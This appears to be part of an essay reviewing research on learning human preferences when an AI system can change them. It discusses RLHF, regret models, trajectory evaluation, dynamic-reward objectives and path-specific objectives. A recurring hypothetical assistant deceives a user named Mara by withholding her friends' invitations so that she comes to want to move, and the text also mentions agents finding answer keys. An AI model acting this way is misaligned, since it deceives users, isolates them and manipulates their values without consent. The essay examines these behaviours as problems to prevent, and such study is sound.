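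They tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched the car obey every traffic law and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with one faster drive and one more cautious one. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the car crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the control group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

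Mara's answers would depend on her assistant in the same way. Suppose she expects it to find her a poor flat, so that life in the new city would be worth 8 instead of 10. Packing then leads to a total of 5 and staying to 6, so she usually picks the ordinary month. A learner that counts only summed reward previously inferred that packing was 1 point better than an ordinary month. It now infers that packing is 1 point worse, even though only Mara's opinion of the assistant has changed.

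Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated world with cliffs, using comparisons from simulated raters. Raters with accurate beliefs about the agent's abilities gave the best result at three of the four levels of random movement tested. When half the agent's moves were random, the average return was −7.36 with raters who knew its limits and −8.45 with raters who assumed perfect play. The researchers recommend showing raters videos of what the system typically does now, but warn that a developer could manipulate raters by leaving out the failures.

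Other researchers build the rater's expectations into the learning method. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that people add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate how the system they are watching would continue. They argue that this requires less of raters than judging regret, because people often don't know the best policy. Their method trains the system on comparisons of segments, without a separate reward model. It did better than the alternatives in most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model, but it did worse when segments were too short or too long.

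In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues also apply regret to training language models. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the model could have written. Their method scores each step by how far it falls short of the best continuation, and takes into account which model produced the text. It beat direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on comparisons without a reward model, on most tests of general helpfulness and mathematics. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, another established method, outperformed the new method on some tests.

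These gains are good evidence that regret is a useful training signal, but weak evidence about human raters. In the mathematics experiments, the preferred solutions were the correct ones, and the helpfulness data were synthetic. Kim and colleagues also cut the last few words off correct solutions and trained models to prefer the complete versions. This improved direct preference optimisation considerably but made little difference to their own method, which suggests that training on regret already rewards reaching the end.

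### Single responses and later consequences

In most comparisons of language models, a rater reads two complete responses to the same request and picks one. The training method treats each response as a path with a single transition and nothing after it, rather than as a segment in the sense used so far. Summed reward and regret therefore agree, and, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, the differences between the preference models effectively disappear.

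A comparison of two final responses leaves out both how the system did the work and how the result later affects the user. An AI agent may have spent hours searching, writing files and sending messages before reporting back. The user usually acts on the response, and the consequences come later.

Suppose two versions of Mara's assistant both write, "I have found three flats that fit your budget." One has spent the month helping her plan, and the other has spent it withholding invitations. A rater who sees only the messages has no reason to prefer either, so the reward model gives both messages the same score. More raters or more comparisons wouldn't help, because the data doesn't include what each assistant did during the month.

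Automatic checks can also leave out how a model reached its answer. Developers now train models on mathematics and coding problems, using software that checks whether an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues credit this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning. A check of the final answer is more reliable than a rater's impression, but it too judges only the destination.

A rater who judges advice as soon as she gets it has to predict how it will turn out, and the system can influence her prediction. Mara's assistant could earn a high rating by falsely telling her that rents in the new city are low, and she would find out only when she saw a lease. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this problem with *RLHS*, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, so an attractive but false prediction earns a lower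 rating. Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The resulting models served users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, including in evaluations with people.

Ratings made in hindsight record the destination better than first impressions do, because the rater no longer has to guess the outcome. They record the path better only if the simulation also reveals what the system did. They also rely on the rater's values staying the same. A year after the move, Mara would rate the covert route 9 and the open route 7, so an assistant trained on those ratings would learn to cut her off from her friends.

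### Judging trajectories as well as results

How an agent carries out a task needs to be evaluated separately from its final answer. Suppose one agent meets a restriction on a website and stops to ask what to do, while another works around it and finishes the task. Someone who compared only their final answers might never learn about the restriction, and could well prefer the second agent's answer.

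*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs by AI systems that write software. Systems that solved nearly the same share of tasks had different working habits, and these habits remained recognisable across projects and programming languages. A score based only on results would not show these differences.

Several groups have therefore begun to score the steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on more than 300 long tasks, with over 67,000 human judgements of individual steps. One purpose is to give partial credit, since an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal has done more than one that fails at the first. Another is to catch agents that reach the right result in undesirable ways, such as by finding the answer key. *OSWorld-Pro* predicts that this behaviour will become more common as agents improve.

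Steps are hard to judge accurately. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 runs in which agents had to find the right file in a software project. Judges who saw the complete record were systematically biased in deciding which steps had contributed to the result. The paper calls this collider bias, a distortion that arises when someone looks for causes after selecting or learning the effect they share. It concludes that such judgements often measure how relevant a step looks rather than whether the agent needed it. A rater who knows that Mara ended up happily settled might likewise credit whatever came before.

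A more basic difficulty in using this research to learn path preferences is that much of it treats a good process as one that is efficient and likely to succeed. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), for example, warns that an agent may reach a correct result by an "inefficient, fragile, or poorly grounded" route. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) scores the structure of an agent's steps so that developers can choose better training examples. Both assess the steps as means to a result. The covert route could score very well on such assessments, because it is quick, involves few steps and leaves Mara no chance to back out.

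Human ratings of trajectories can come closer to what Mara cares about. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asked 30 people to watch how agents responded after causing harm on a computer, for instance by sending a spam email. Each person judged ten such situations. Because the harm had already happened, the ratings concern how an agent behaves afterward, such as whether and how it puts things right. They don't record whether the person would have accepted the harmful step in exchange for a good result. Mara's raters would have to judge the harmful step itself, which they could do only if the log included the invitations she never received.

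## Learning values that change along the path

Mara ranks the covert route last before she takes it and first afterward. RLHF fits one reward function to all of a person's answers, so it can't represent this change. It also doesn't account for the assistant's ability to change her future answers.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model that represents both. A Markov decision process, the usual model of a task in reinforcement learning, has one reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of possible values for the person, each written θ and with its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the state, so the same person can give the same transition a reward of 10 today and −100 next year.

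They let θ include beliefs and moods as well as lasting values, because current methods for learning rewards can't cleanly separate them. They also assume that the system already knows every θ and how its actions would change θ. A real system would have to estimate all this, but even perfect knowledge would not settle which reward function should count.

### Adding up what the person feels

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes or remains a believer if the system shows them, and returns to his natural state if it does nothing.

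| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Reward from Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he always wants to see it. No policy is best under both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

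Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob gives at each moment. Bob gives -100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and +100 points each time after that.

| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer. His original objection counts only once, because after the first step he no longer holds it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to using this sum.

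A defender of the sum could reply that Bob really does gain 800 points, but this requires scores from different selves to be on a common scale, which was also a difficulty for Pettigrew's weights. Carroll and colleagues give another example that shows why the scale matters. A person's original values give 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Her altered values give 25 and 20. Both sets favour leaving her alone by 5 points at every step. Yet over ten steps, never influencing her totals 50, while influencing her on every step except the last totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The sum favours the second policy only because she gives higher scores after her values change, even though she would reject that policy with either set of values.

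Bob might try to protect himself by reporting a larger penalty, such as −10,000. But if the believing Bob could also adjust his scores to get his way, he would raise them too, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop.

### Serving the values someone started with

Another option is to score every step by the person's initial values. A system that ignores later values seems to have no reason to change them, and in Bob's case it would leave him alone.

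Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which serving a person's initial values goes wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life −10. His initial values still favour poetry at every step, so an assistant that served them would make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it ran. After 20 steps as a poet, his total would be −200 by the values he then held. The −10 could be any negative number, so there is no limit to how miserable this rule can make someone.

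This case also shows that a system can have a reason to change someone's values even when it gives the new values no weight. The assistant's goal is for Derek to write poetry, and he comes to hate it as a side effect.

Initial values can also trap people. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his reward function, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifts back to his natural state, it will turn him into a believer again, even though he won't want that at the time. Learning his values afresh every few months might not help, because he would be a believer each time.

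### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's values count. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the reward for step t under values θ. The person's values are θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end, and θ̃ₜ is the values she would have had at step t if the system had done nothing. Under each rule, the system maximises the expected value of the formula, except in the last row, which gives a test that a policy must pass.

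| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it. | It rewards changing people so that they give higher scores, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θₙ) | People often judge better in hindsight. | It gives earlier objections no weight, so it allows almost any influence. |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | A system that ignores later values should have no reason to change them. | It can lock values in, or make someone miserable, as with Derek. |
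| Natural shifts reward | Σ rₜ(θ̃ₜ) | Values develop without AI, and the system should follow that development. | It can't help people improve on that development, and it still makes Derek a poet. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave θ to develop as it would have anyway | Real-time reward seems safe once influence is ruled out. | It often leaves inaction as the only option. |
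| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the next step only | A system that can't see ahead can't plan to change anyone. | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen θ* | One set of values is the right one. | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person. |
| ParetoUD | For every θ, Σ rₜ(θ) is at least as high as under inaction, and no other policy that passes is better for one θ and worse for none | No self should be worse off because the system exists. | It often permits only inaction. |

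Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged reward, since it would evaluate everything by the values people would have after ideal reflection. The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, the requirement that every self find the policy at least as good as inaction.

Developers rarely choose one of these rules deliberately, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods approximate some of them. They compare RLHF for language models to final reward because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. RLHF can also count as myopic because it usually trains on one response at a time. They acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, including one about what counts as a step.

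Several of the rules need a policy of doing nothing as a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues also define influence by comparison with such a policy. Doing nothing is easy to imagine for an assistant that Mara could switch off, but harder for a news feed, which has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

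Another example shows why none of these formulas is likely to work in every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for a nudge. Once energised, she gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for a nudge. Bob's case has the same numbers and the same transitions. Many people would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. The numbers leave out how each change works and whether the person could resist it, which Ammann's account of legitimacy is meant to assess.

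In examples this simple, a better questionnaire could plausibly have revealed a difference missing from the numbers. But a general-purpose assistant would encounter a great many situations like these and would have to find the relevant difference in each one.

### Three of the rules applied to Mara

Under initial reward, Mara's present scores settle the matter, so the assistant takes the open route.

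Final reward scores each path by the values she holds at its end. The open route gets 7 and the covert route gets 9. Staying gets 6, because her values don't change if she stays. The assistant therefore takes the covert route and cuts her off from her friends.

ParetoUD requires the approval of both her present and later selves.

| | Present Mara | Later Mara | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open route compared with staying | 7 against 6 | 7 against 4 | Yes |
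| Covert route compared with staying | 2 against 6 | 9 against 4 | No |

The open route passes and the covert route fails. Staying also passes, since it is never worse than itself, but both selves prefer the open route, so the assistant takes it. This rule doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's, which is an advantage over adding or averaging them. Multiplying all of later Mara's scores by ten would not change the result.

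If the deduction for the open route rises from 3 points to 5, both selves score it 5. Later Mara still prefers it to staying, by 5 to 4, but present Mara prefers staying, by 6 to 5. Neither route now passes, so the assistant may only leave her where she is.

That result is easy to accept because present Mara now wants to stay. The rule is more troubling when the veto comes from a Mara who may never exist. Suppose the cost is 3 again and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the move makes Mara so homesick that she rates the new life 5 and the old one 9. Homesick Mara scores the open route 2 and staying 9, so the rule forbids the assistant from helping with the move, although present Mara wants it and would very probably be glad of it. The rule gives a veto to every set of values that some policy could produce, however unlikely, even if the assistant would never follow that policy. A more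 persuasive assistant could produce more possible Maras, so it would face more possible vetoes.

ParetoUD does sometimes permit action. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the would-be cook and Taylor the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either one. When the rule permits only inaction, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether to build the system at all. That seems too strict for Mara's assistant, because almost anyone who moves to a new city could turn out to be homesick.

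### Why a short planning horizon does not help enough

Turning Bob into a believer increases reward only from the third step, so a system that looked one or two steps ahead wouldn't do it. This suggests limiting how far ahead systems plan, an idea Carroll and colleagues partly support. A system can't learn a plan that takes ten steps if it considers only five, and a shorter horizon leaves less time to make up for any reward lost while influencing someone. They also prove a result for simple settings in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't go back to the original one. In these settings, if real-time reward per step is higher in the long run with influence than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always influence the person.

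But some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait gets a higher reward than ordinary news on the first step, then leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes reward over a longer horizon avoids clickbait, so shortening the horizon to one step causes the harm. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a longer horizon could then favor other strategies, such as getting users addicted.

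Mara's assistant could also do harm with a short horizon. Suppose it scores points for the time she spends looking at flats with it this week. If it holds back Thursday's dinner invitation, she is free that evening and may spend it looking at flats. The assistant could end her friendships without planning to, because it only has to notice each week that she does more flat-hunting when she has fewer dinners. If it were instead scored by her own rewards for the coming month, it would avoid the covert route, but it would also refuse to help her pack, because packing lowers her reward by 3 points and the benefit comes later.

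It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but pick whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results of its choices, it gradually learns which sequences of videos produce long sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough and the environment is stable, this process converges on the same behaviour as explicit long-term planning. Real platforms meet those conditions only roughly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

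### A reward for the change itself

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions evaluate what happens in the world but don't explicitly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Bob can express his dislike of being turned into a believer only by giving a low score to the action that does it. This works when the action always has that effect. But holding back an invitation might be kind when Mara is ill, and at another time be part of a plan to make her want to leave.

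One way to fill the gap is to add a term for the change in values:

score for a step = R(s, a, s′) + C(θ, a, θ′)

R is the ordinary reward for action a and the change of state from s to s′. C scores the change in the person's values from θ to θ′, given the action that caused it. Both terms have to come from the same self, and the designer still has to choose which self that is.

To see what C would do, suppose again that Mara's penalty for the covert route consists of 2 points for losing her friends and 6 for the assistant secretly changing what she wanted. A system that learned only R would miss the 6 points. The table uses her present values throughout.

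| | Open route | Staying | Covert route |
|---|---|---|---|
| R only | 7 | 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| With C = −6 for changing her values secretly | 7 | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| With C = −6 for changing her values in any way | 7 − 6 = 1 | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

With R alone, the assistant takes the covert route, even though it is using the values Mara held before the deception. When C penalises only secret changes to her values, the assistant takes the open route. When C penalises any change to them, the assistant keeps her at home. Both routes give Mara the same later values, so C must depend on the action to penalise the routes differently.

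The term would therefore let a system represent Mara's objection, but it would not determine whose objection counts. Later Mara subtracts only 1 point in total for the covert route, so under final reward the assistant would still take it. Choosing C is also difficult in practice. A designer could write it by hand, since the formulas that Carroll and colleagues consider can depend on the values at every step, but the penalty would then reflect the designer's view of acceptable influence. Learning it from Mara would mean asking her to judge ways of being changed. The system would also need to detect when her values had changed, which is difficult even when nobody is trying to influence her.

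### Telling change from noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral judgements vary over several days. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

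Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it least often when nearly all the features favoured one patient.

People can change an answer without changing their values. The open route leads staying by only 1 point for Mara, so under the logistic formula that RLHF uses, she picks it 73% of the time. If she answered twice, her answers would differ 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39% of the time, even if her values never changed. The open and covert routes are 5 points apart, so she would contradict herself about them only about 1% of the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability they found is more than random noise, partly because people were less stable on comparisons they found difficult. But under the formula, fixed values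 would produce that pattern too. Some questions were also repeated within a single session of about 22 minutes, and few people revise their moral values that quickly.

Their other measure is better evidence of change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Models fitted to only sixty answers each would differ somewhat by chance, but chance alone wouldn't make them differ more as the time between sessions increased. Agreement did fall with time, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time explained little of the variation.

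Some people varied much more than others. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures and found 147 in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. When a neural network was trained on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the number of questions since training grew, and this decline was clear in three of four tests.

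Many of the people with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. A system should follow their later answers if they were working out what they really thought, but their earlier answers if they were tired and taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

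The study followed people for only about eight days, even if they completed all five sessions, and its participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients. No AI system was trying to influence them, so the study shows how unsteady the data can be without that influence. A learner would keep adjusting to noise if it treated every changed answer as a change in values, but it would miss what happened to Mara if it dismissed all such changes as noise.

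### Assistants that hold people back

Two 2026 proposals for handling changing values focus on different dangers. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with assistants that keep people as they were. In their model, a person's values move towards those of her neighbours and towards an "optimal" set of values for her social environment, which keeps changing. Her assistant's running estimate of her values lags behind them, and the assistant pulls her back towards that estimate.

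When the environment changes at a steady speed v, and leaving the neighbours aside, the person ends up behind it by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ),

where w is how quickly she adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate. With their default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles her lag. If it updated half as fast, it would triple it.

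The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is v / λ, which doesn't depend on α. However strongly the assistant holds her back, it seems to understand her equally well, so she has no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. If institutions also follow people's values, slower change in people slows the institutions too. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to their environment, society changes at half its outside pace when assistants have no pull, and at a third of that pace with the default settings.

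Tomašev and colleagues prove that any constant pull makes people worse off in the version of their model with one person and steady change. This is not very surprising, because the model defines the environment's values as best and the assistant's only effect on the person's values is to pull them backwards. But a person might be glad of that pull if the people around her were coming to accept cruelty. Parfit's young nobleman would have welcomed an assistant that kept returning him to his ideals. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, but their formula for well-being doesn't count this as a benefit.

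Their remedy is to weaken the pull when a person's values are far from those that best suit her circumstances, and to update the estimate faster. To weaken the pull, the assistant would need to know which values suit her best, which is at least as hard as knowing what she values now. The assistant could update faster without knowing this, but it would become more sensitive to the noise that Keswani and colleagues found. The basic model also can't represent the covert route, because its assistant never pushes anyone towards values she hasn't held before. The model is more useful as a warning about an assistant that keeps offering Mara only what she liked last year.

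### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence what people want whether or not anyone intends it. They object to ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their alternative, published as a workshop paper in February 2026, lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The constraints are meant to apply to the whole course of a person's changing values, so Mara's covert route is a natural test of them.

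| Constraint | What it requires | Does it stop the covert route? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit. | Probably not. Losing her friends removes a reason to stay, so she feels less torn. |
| Reflective endorsement | By her final values, she would not much prefer a different path that was readily available. | No. Later Mara scores this route highest. |
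| Bounded influence | Her values don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. | Only if it also stops an open route that changes her values at the same pace. |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't increase factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences. | Yes. She comes to believe that her friends lost interest in her. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what she wants, the system keeps her options open. | Probably. It takes away the old life she might have preferred. |

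Reflective endorsement favours the covert route. Mara would prefer it to the open route by 9 to 7 under her final values, so only the open route leaves her dissatisfied, by 2 points. The constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because the system can produce the approval it needs.

Bounded influence measures how far someone's values move, so it doesn't distinguish a change she directed from one that happened without her knowledge. The formula also compares average values under the two policies, so a system that pushed people at random in opposite directions could change everyone's values a lot while leaving the average the same. Comparing whole distributions would fix the problem with averages, but still wouldn't account for how the change came about.

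Epistemic integrity is the constraint that most clearly rules out the covert route, because the assistant leaves Mara with a false belief. It would do less to stop an assistant that told her only true things about her friends, chosen to make her like them less. Kanwal and Tran call their framework a starting point and leave others to choose the limits, distance measures and baseline. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. That would permit much more influence, though how much more would depend on the tutor.

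## Asking about destinations and paths separately

If an assistant asks Mara only about whole routes, each answer combines how much she wants the new life with how much she minds the way there. The assistant can separate the two by also asking how much she wants the new life, regardless of the route, and subtracting that from her answer about each whole route.

Suppose it asks how likely she would be to choose each of three options over staying where she is. In one, she finds herself settled in the new life without having to move. The other two are the open and covert routes, described in full.

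| Option compared with staying | Mara's chance of choosing it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Being placed in the new life | 98% | 4 |
| Open route | 73% | 1 |
| Covert route | 2% | −4 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it, so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0. Under the logistic rule that RLHF uses, they equal the difference between the two options' scores. Mara's first answer therefore puts the new life 4 points above the old one. The open route scores 1 point above staying, so the route itself lowers the score by 4 − 1 = 3 points. The covert route scores 4 points below staying, so it lowers the score by 4 − (−4) = 8 points. Her rating of her old life cancels out because it appears in all three comparisons.

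The assistant asks for probabilities because three plain choices would show only that Mara accepts the first two options and refuses the third. But when probabilities are very high or very low, rounding can noticeably change the result. If Mara rounds to whole percentages, answers of 98% and 2% give the covert route a penalty of 7.8, while 99% and 1% give it a penalty of 9.2.

Economists have used a similar design on real people. In *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey to ask Americans how likely they were to choose each of several hypothetical places to live. They varied features such as income, crime and distance from family to estimate the non-monetary cost of moving separately from the appeal of each place. The cost averaged about a year's income. It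 was 34% of income for people who called themselves mobile and 230% for those who called themselves rooted. About 20% of people had no cost or a negative one. Even a move within ten minutes' walk, which would leave most of a person's life as it was, had a cost of about 62% of income.

People who later moved had given answers that implied much lower moving costs, which is good evidence that the hypothetical questions measured something real. But the survey covered ordinary moves, so it doesn't show whether people can quantify how much they mind being deceived.

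### When the subtraction fails

The logistic rule has a parameter for how closely choices follow scores, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, and the calculation assumes that this parameter is the same for every question Mara answers. If she were less consistent throughout, so that all her log-odds halved, the costs would come out as 1.5 and 4, but she would still rank the options the same way. Confusion about only one question would be a bigger problem. If being placed in a new life seemed so odd to her that her log-odds for it fell from 4 to 2, the assistant would put the costs at 1 and 6. People also depart from the rule in systematic ways, for example by giving extra weight to losses, and more answers of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

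It also assumes that a route's penalty is the same whatever the destination. The assistant can check this with a second city where Mara rates life 12. If the assumption holds, all three log-odds should rise by 2, to 6, 3 and −2. If the covert route stays at −4, its penalty has risen to 10, and a fixed penalty describes her preferences badly.

A route can also make the destination worse. Mara might expect to be lonely after the covert route, so that the new life would be worth 7 instead of 10. Three of the 8 points would then come from the destination and 5 from the path. To separate the two, the assistant would have to ask her about being placed in that lonelier life.

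The hardest assumption is that Mara's answer to the first question rates only the destination. Being placed somewhere overnight is itself a path, and she may dislike it. If she subtracts 2 points for that, her dislike of the two routes is again measured as 1 and 6 points. The gap between the routes is still 5 points, because it doesn't depend on this question. An assistant that only has to choose between two routes to the same life can therefore leave the question out. An assistant that has to tell whether she dislikes the new life or dislikes moving needs it.

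Observed behaviour is a poor substitute for asking people about destinations and paths separately. Ransom (2026), in *New Developments in Understanding Why People Do Not Move*, reviews attempts to infer moving costs from where people live. One well-known estimate was $312,000, while the published version of the survey study put the average at $54,000. Part of the difference arises because people may stay out of a lasting preference for where they live, or because they never heard of a job elsewhere, and a model that omits these reasons counts them as moving costs.

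### Prices and prohibitions

An assistant that knows how undesirable each route is can weigh that against the destination, so that a good enough life justifies any route to it, or it can rule out certain routes wherever they lead. In Mara's original choice, the assistant would pick the open route under either method. If the open route isn't available and the new life is attractive enough, the first method allows a route that the second rules out.

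| Situation | Staying | Open route | Covert route | If costs can be traded off | If the covert route is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New life worth 10 | 6 | 7 | 2 | Open route | Open route |
| New life worth 10, no open route | 6 | – | 2 | Stay | Stay |
| New life worth 16, no open route | 6 | – | 8 | Covert route | Stay |

Mara's answers can help show which method fits her. The assistant can describe better and better destinations and see whether her chance of accepting the covert route ever rises. If it stays near zero, she is treating the route as forbidden. In a 1997 paper, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called values that people resist trading off "protected values".

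A very large number doesn't always indicate a prohibition. Nextgov's *Why Some Americans Won't Move, Even for a Higher Salary* (2019) reports an earlier version of the survey study, which considered a 1,000-mile move away from family and friends to a more expensive place with less agreeable values. For the median rooted person, the cost was "infinite". But that move combines a hard path with an unattractive destination, so the figure doesn't show that any particular way of moving was prohibited.

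Prohibitions also protect people from an assistant's mistakes about destinations. Suppose the new life is really worth 10, but the assistant misjudges it as 16 and no open route exists. If the assistant weighs the covert route's drawbacks against the value of the new life, it takes that route and leaves Mara at 2. If the route is ruled out, she stays at 6 despite the mistake. An assistant that searches through many possible lives for the best one is especially likely to pick one it has overrated, so this error may be common. However, the prohibition leaves Mara 2 points worse off when the life really is worth 16.

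Of the five reasons for rejecting a path, burdens along the way are the clearest case for weighing against the benefits of the destination, since the same person bears the burdens and gets the benefits. The risk of being stranded can be weighed too, as the chance that Mara will want to return multiplied by the loss if she can't, although it is often better to make return possible. Objections to the means call for a prohibition when the means deceive someone or harm other people, because Mara can't consent on her friends' behalf. She might reasonably trade off a milder objection, such as to an assistant that nags. Someone unwilling to go alone needs an offer in which others go too. If Mara is biased toward her present state, the assistant should neither include that bias in the trade-off nor correct it silently. It can show her the comparison starting from the destination and let her decide.

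### Removing the incentive to use a path

A third approach changes what the assistant gets credit for, so that taking a forbidden route no longer helps it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin with parts of the world they call delicate, such as a person's political beliefs. A good reward for these parts is hard to write down, and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

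In their method, the designer first marks what is delicate and chooses a default action. The system then predicts how the delicate part would develop after that default. Finally, it scores each action as though the delicate part had developed that way, whatever the action would do to it. The score therefore excludes any benefit an action would produce by changing the delicate part.

In their illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. A path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, so the agent scores the short path as though the person were still there, even if it pushes them. The short path then earns nothing, and the agent takes the long one. If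 the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

A penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, since 10 − 11 = −1 is worse than 1. But if the ice cream were worth 13, the penalised agent would push for a total of 2, while the path-specific agent would still go the long way. The path-specific objective therefore works like a prohibition when the agent chooses its means, and nobody has to find the right penalty.

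In Mara's case, the designer could mark her friendships as delicate and make passing on every invitation the default. When the assistant evaluates withholding an invitation, it assumes her friendships have continued as usual, so she doesn't come to want to leave. The covert route then scores 6, no better than staying, and the open route scores 7. The assistant avoids the covert route without knowing that she would subtract 8 points for it.

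The objective removes a reason to do harm but doesn't forbid it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something that counts towards its score. But an agent can still cause harm unintentionally. An assistant that filled Mara's evenings with flat viewings could end her friendships, because the objective gives it no reason to protect them.

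Farquhar and colleagues found this limit in a simulated recommendation service in which users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Their objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They say the method is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, which is difficult to prove. The designer also needs to have a causal model of the situation and to decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral choice. Mara's answers about routes could inform that choice.

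### Judging a change from one value to another

The methods so far treat a change in Mara's wishes as a side effect of a route. In moral graph elicitation, people judge such changes directly, so their judgments could provide data for the missing reward for value change. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation.

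Each participant chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one about the weapons used in the Capitol riot. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and turned their replies into a "values card". Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

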